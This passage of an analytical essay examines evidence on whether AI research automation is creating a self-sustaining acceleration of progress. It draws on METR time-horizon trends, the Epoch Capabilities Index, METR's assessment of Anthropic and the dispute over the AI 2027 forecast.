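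*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for a whole economy. Its model includes feedback between fields of research and a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

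That last condition is hard to meet because the wider loops also run through factories, power stations and construction sites. A simulation that lets money become research capacity easily could therefore reach its singularity too soon. Political opposition can slow these loops further. According to figures that Cunningham and his co-authors quote from The Economist, local resistance got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

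One of these loops, the financial one, is already operating, though it differs somewhat from the simplest models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. The loop therefore depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken if they lost confidence, even while the technology was improving.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

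*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure the software loop as it currently operates. Progress can sustain its own acceleration when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the rise in research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the rise in capability that comes from more efficient software

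The first number is about 1, as in the earlier calculation. For the third, Cunningham and his co-authors measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and use the relationship between compute and index scores. They assume that better software has the same effect as more training compute, which gives a value of about 6.5. The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

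The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The feedback loop would then have a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain in productivity over the same 16 points.

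Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own estimate, and it concerns people's work, which is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. One of METR's *Notes* (2026) uses Anthropic's report of an eightfold rise in merged code to argue that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points is just over 4% per point, which would make the loop's strength 0.28.

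But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the latest nine points, each of them added about 15%, and the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors expect the return per point to be rising, since newer models help with research far more than early ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but that increase in AI use doesn't show how much more research the company gets done.

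The first number is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold is above 40%. In a METR note about *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

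An acceleration in AI research might also do less for the rest of the world than we would expect from these numbers. AI could become much better at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. The loop would then speed up progress in algorithms more than it sped up gains in AI's usefulness elsewhere.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In Cunningham's formula, that is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If the other two numbers are unchanged, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points.

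Naam's supporting evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. Inside OpenAI, AI working without help completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Its time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 15 minutes. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five extra index points double the time horizon, Naam estimates that benchmarks would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. He also notes that, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

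This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because the 16-fold gap compares two levels, while the loop depends on how much research productivity rises as capability improves. AI could be far less useful than benchmarks suggest and still become more useful quickly.

The size of any shortfall also depends on the scale used to measure capability. By the same rule of thumb, requiring research to become 15% more productive per index point is equivalent to requiring it to become about 2.2 times as productive each time the time horizon doubles, though the second sounds much harder to meet. The choice of scale stops mattering only when both halves of the loop (the effect of better AI on research and the effect of more research on AI) use the same measure of capability.

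More relevantly, Naam observes that OpenAI's results in July were close to the average for the first seven months of 2026. If newer models were making research much easier to automate, the 15-minute horizon should have grown over that period.

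## What the record of AI progress says about a constant rate

Naam's figures cover seven months at one company, which is too short to show whether growth is speeding up. Some measures of AI capability go back to 2019, which is long enough to estimate the improvement rate k and check whether it has stayed constant.

### Estimating k from data

If I grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope k. Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate:

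k = (ln I2 − ln I1)/(t2 − t1)

In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a time horizon of 320 minutes. The natural logarithms differ by 1.67 and the releases are nine months apart, so k is about 2.2 per year and the doubling time is just under four months.

A straight line passes through any two points, so this estimate can't test whether k is constant. With more models, researchers usually fit the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the points. They can then compare the slopes for different periods. If k is constant, the slopes should agree, apart from measurement error.

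Measurement error matters much more over short periods. If the last measurement is 20% too high, a two-point estimate of k will be too high by 0.18 over one year, but by only 0.03 over six years.

### Time horizons

METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later. The first row of the table uses METR's original set of tasks, and the other rows use the revised set it introduced in January 2026.

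| Period | Doubling time | k per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 1.2 | 12-fold |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 1.3 | 13-fold |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 1.9 | 48-fold |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 2.8 | about 290-fold |

A forecaster who started from a one-hour horizon would predict a 12-hour horizon two years later using the oldest rate, and a horizon of about seven working weeks using the newest.

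The pattern in the table is consistent with acceleration, but the later periods contain fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revised figures, notes that the earlier sign of a speed-up was based on only six data points. It estimates the newer pace at tenfold a year, or k = 2.3.

The mix of tasks limits how far we can trust the recent values. According to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, 66 of the 170 tasks in METR's original set take a person no more than 30 seconds. The revised set has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, up from 14.

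For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%. This works well if the model fails at many tasks, but once it succeeds at most of the long ones, the 50% point depends on a few results or lies beyond the longest task in the set. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours.

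In March, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. The correction has little effect on the trend, because lowering the last point by 20% reduces a two-year estimate of k by about 0.1.

The task set's upper limit is a bigger problem. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

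Time horizons therefore show that k roughly doubled around 2024, but they don't show what has happened to it since early 2026. Anthropic has used a doubling time of about four months, which gives k = 2.1, somewhat below METR's fastest estimate.

The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that it came mostly from letting models use more computation while they answer, as Ord has argued, in which case the old pace could return. Two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, would still leave horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. In the constant-rate model, this equals raising the initial level I0 tenfold without changing k, so AI would stay about two years ahead of the old trend.

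### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no upper limit in hours and draws on many more tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

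Plotted over time, the index is close to a straight line with one bend, but a straight line corresponds to a constant k only if the score has the form a + c ln I, where a and c are constants. A constant k then adds ck points a year.

If I is the time horizon, Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon gives a value for c. Fifteen points a year is then three doublings a year, or k = 2.1, and the earlier pace of about eight points a year is k = 1.1. These values are close to METR's estimates for the same periods, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because the rule of thumb already ties the index to the time horizon.

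Epoch AI looked for a similar acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted the data best across those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves fitted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

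If two lines are the right description, the constant-rate model held before the bend around 2024 and again after it, with a higher k. The bend would then not be evidence of recursive self-improvement, because it came with a change of method, and as late as February 2025 AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity.

The growth rate of a total can also rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue is 11, then 40, then 190, then 1,270. It grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total.

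AI revenue has followed this pattern. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports growth of 3.2-fold in one year and 4.7-fold in the next, followed by an annualised rate of 8-fold. He attributes the trend towards tenfold growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total. Continued high growth depends on whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once there is little of the market left to take from OpenAI. The same revenue looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart covering several years, so such a chart can hide a large change in k.

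### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent rise in k comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the first detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up research at a leading company.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held around fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

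METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Team members disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the central estimate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, quotes the assessment that the company seems to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. If the index works like a logarithm of intelligence, the growth rate k for Anthropic's models has nearly doubled.

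#### How robust the estimate is

The 95% interval covers statistical error within one method, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less finely tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

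The lower figure fits better with Epoch AI's index, in which the best public score has risen at roughly the same pace since late 2024. A company's trend can also steepen because the company is catching up with its rivals, even if the field's best models are improving no faster.

Public scores leave out models that companies use internally, though. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

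Including the unreleased models changes the shape of the curve as well as its slope. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. They do make it less likely, but three models from four months can't establish a new trend, especially since METR notes that they score close to the maximum on more and more of Anthropic's tests.

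The index also consists mostly of tasks that a computer or another model can grade. METR warned that progress on messier work may have sped up less. And if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would look like acceleration.

#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research when it announced the model in April 2026.

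The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI caused about 0.8 of the increase and other changes caused 0.2. Without AI's help, Anthropic would improve at 1.2 times the old pace. AI would therefore account for about 40% of the company's current progress, and people and compute for the rest.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

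A doubled pace is consistent with a feedback loop too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Suppose every gain in capability leads, through better research, to a further gain s times as large, where s is the strength of the loop. One unit of progress from people and compute then produces 1 + s + s² + ... units in total, which equals 1/(1 − s) if s is below 1. At s = 0.5, progress settles at twice the pace it would have without feedback.

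On METR's central figures, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of 1.67, which corresponds to s = 0.4. That is within the range of 0.28 to 0.56 implied by the staff and survey estimates of productivity, and well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But this calculation assumes that every round of feedback has already taken effect. If only the first round has, then 1 + s = 1.67 and s is 0.67. With METR's higher figure of a threefold pace, the same first-round calculation would put s at about 1.1, above the threshold. The assessment therefore doesn't settle whether the loop will level off at a higher constant rate.

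Evidence about bottlenecks would help distinguish these cases. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

#### What the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

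ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

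His reason for the redactions is serious, since a list of what works best would be valuable to competitors. It is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Information that would let outsiders estimate s would also let rivals copy the methods, so independent reviewers with full access may be the only practical solution. METR was largely independent, though one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

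Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to want such reviewers. In August it said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

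Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The team's finding is somewhat more credible because they did not expect it.

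### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures automation directly, with an index that sorts its AI research and development work by how much of it Claude does, from helping a person to working alone. In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work. By August it led 26%, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how generously they score it could affect the result.

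A share can't grow at a constant rate indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%. Claude's share of the work it led rose 26-fold in six months, from 1% to 26%, and at that rate it would pass 100% by mid-November. An S-shaped curve, in which the odds grow at a constant rate instead, stays below 100%. The odds rose about 35-fold, from 1 to 99 to 26 to 74, and another 35-fold rise would bring the share to about 92% in February 2027. thezvi quotes a slower extrapolation by Todd, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and comes close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

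Two measurements can't support either forecast. The last tenth of the work may be far harder to automate than the first, because it includes choosing what to work on.

The index also gives little information about speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% without help, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times, assuming the percentages are shares of working time. Most of a doubling in speed would have to come from assistance with work that people still lead, as Anthropic's researchers described.

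The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model in October thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly found the report's survey too small and too coarse to support the company's conclusion.

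The 12-fold and twofold estimates could be consistent. Forethought's simulation uses an exponent of about 0.3 on labour, so twelve times as much labour would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If software provides half of all progress, the total pace would rise about 1.6-fold. These figures are close to METR's, but the match may be a coincidence because the exponent is a guess and the polls probably exaggerate.

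Counting code has similar weaknesses. Kwa (2026) is the source of the earlier argument that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies at least a doubling of researchers' output. He has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead ran a small test of the quality of the results. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

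Two papers are a very small sample, and people may judge an answer to their own research question harshly. Still, the result fits the other evidence. AI now does a large part of the coding and experimental work quickly, while people still supply much of the judgement about which results are worth having. An agent that can run experiments but can't tell whether they answer the question will speed up a research team without replacing it.

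### Exponential or faster than exponential

A rising k has led some forecasters to fit curves that grow faster than an exponential. The best-known dispute about this concerns the *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025. One of its models estimated when AI's time horizon on coding tasks would be long enough for AI to replace human programmers. The model gave roughly equal weight to an ordinary exponential and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

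Each doubling on the second curve takes 10% less time than the one before, like the earlier cycles, so the curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of its first doubling, or 50 months if that doubling takes five.

The blogger titotal criticized this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was that the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is at the start. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, if the first doubling always takes five months.

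| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time with constant doublings | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 5.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds | 19 | 7.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 29 | 12.0 years | 4.0 years |

A system that could barely do anything would be less than a year behind one that could do 15 minutes of work. A defender of the curve could fairly reply that a much weaker system would also have a longer first doubling, so both numbers should change together. But the result then depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and on how much shorter each later one is, which the forecasters set at 10% by judgement. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the first row would take 4.0 years instead of 3.1.

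titotal also objected that the curve did not match the past. A rough calculation supports this. Between GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon doubled about ten and a half times in six years. If the next doubling takes five months and each earlier one was longer by the same rule, those doublings should have taken eight and a half years. The curve fits the two endpoints only if the next doubling takes about three and a half months.

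The forecasters had arguments for acceleration that did not depend on the fit. They thought going from one-month to two-month tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also argued that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time can never reach. The second argument is correct, but as Ord's coordinate singularity shows, an infinite horizon can come from how we measure ability, and we can't infer from it how fast research will go. The model also made progress speed up as AI took over research, so even its "exponential" version was faster than exponential. titotal reasonably complained that these choices had little support from data, and the forecasters later replaced the model.

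His criticism doesn't show that growth is exponential, because the fact that many different curves pass through METR's few data points is equally a problem for anyone who extends the straight line. After *AI 2027* appeared, progress was faster than a doubling every five months. METR's estimates rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in just under a year.

That year of data can't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and first doubles in three and a half months. After one year, it would be 10.8 hours with a constant doubling time and 15.8 hours with a shrinking one. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 lies between the two, and its original interval of 6 to 98 hours includes both. After two years, the curves are far apart, at 116 hours and about 2,000 hours, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons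 beyond 16 hours.
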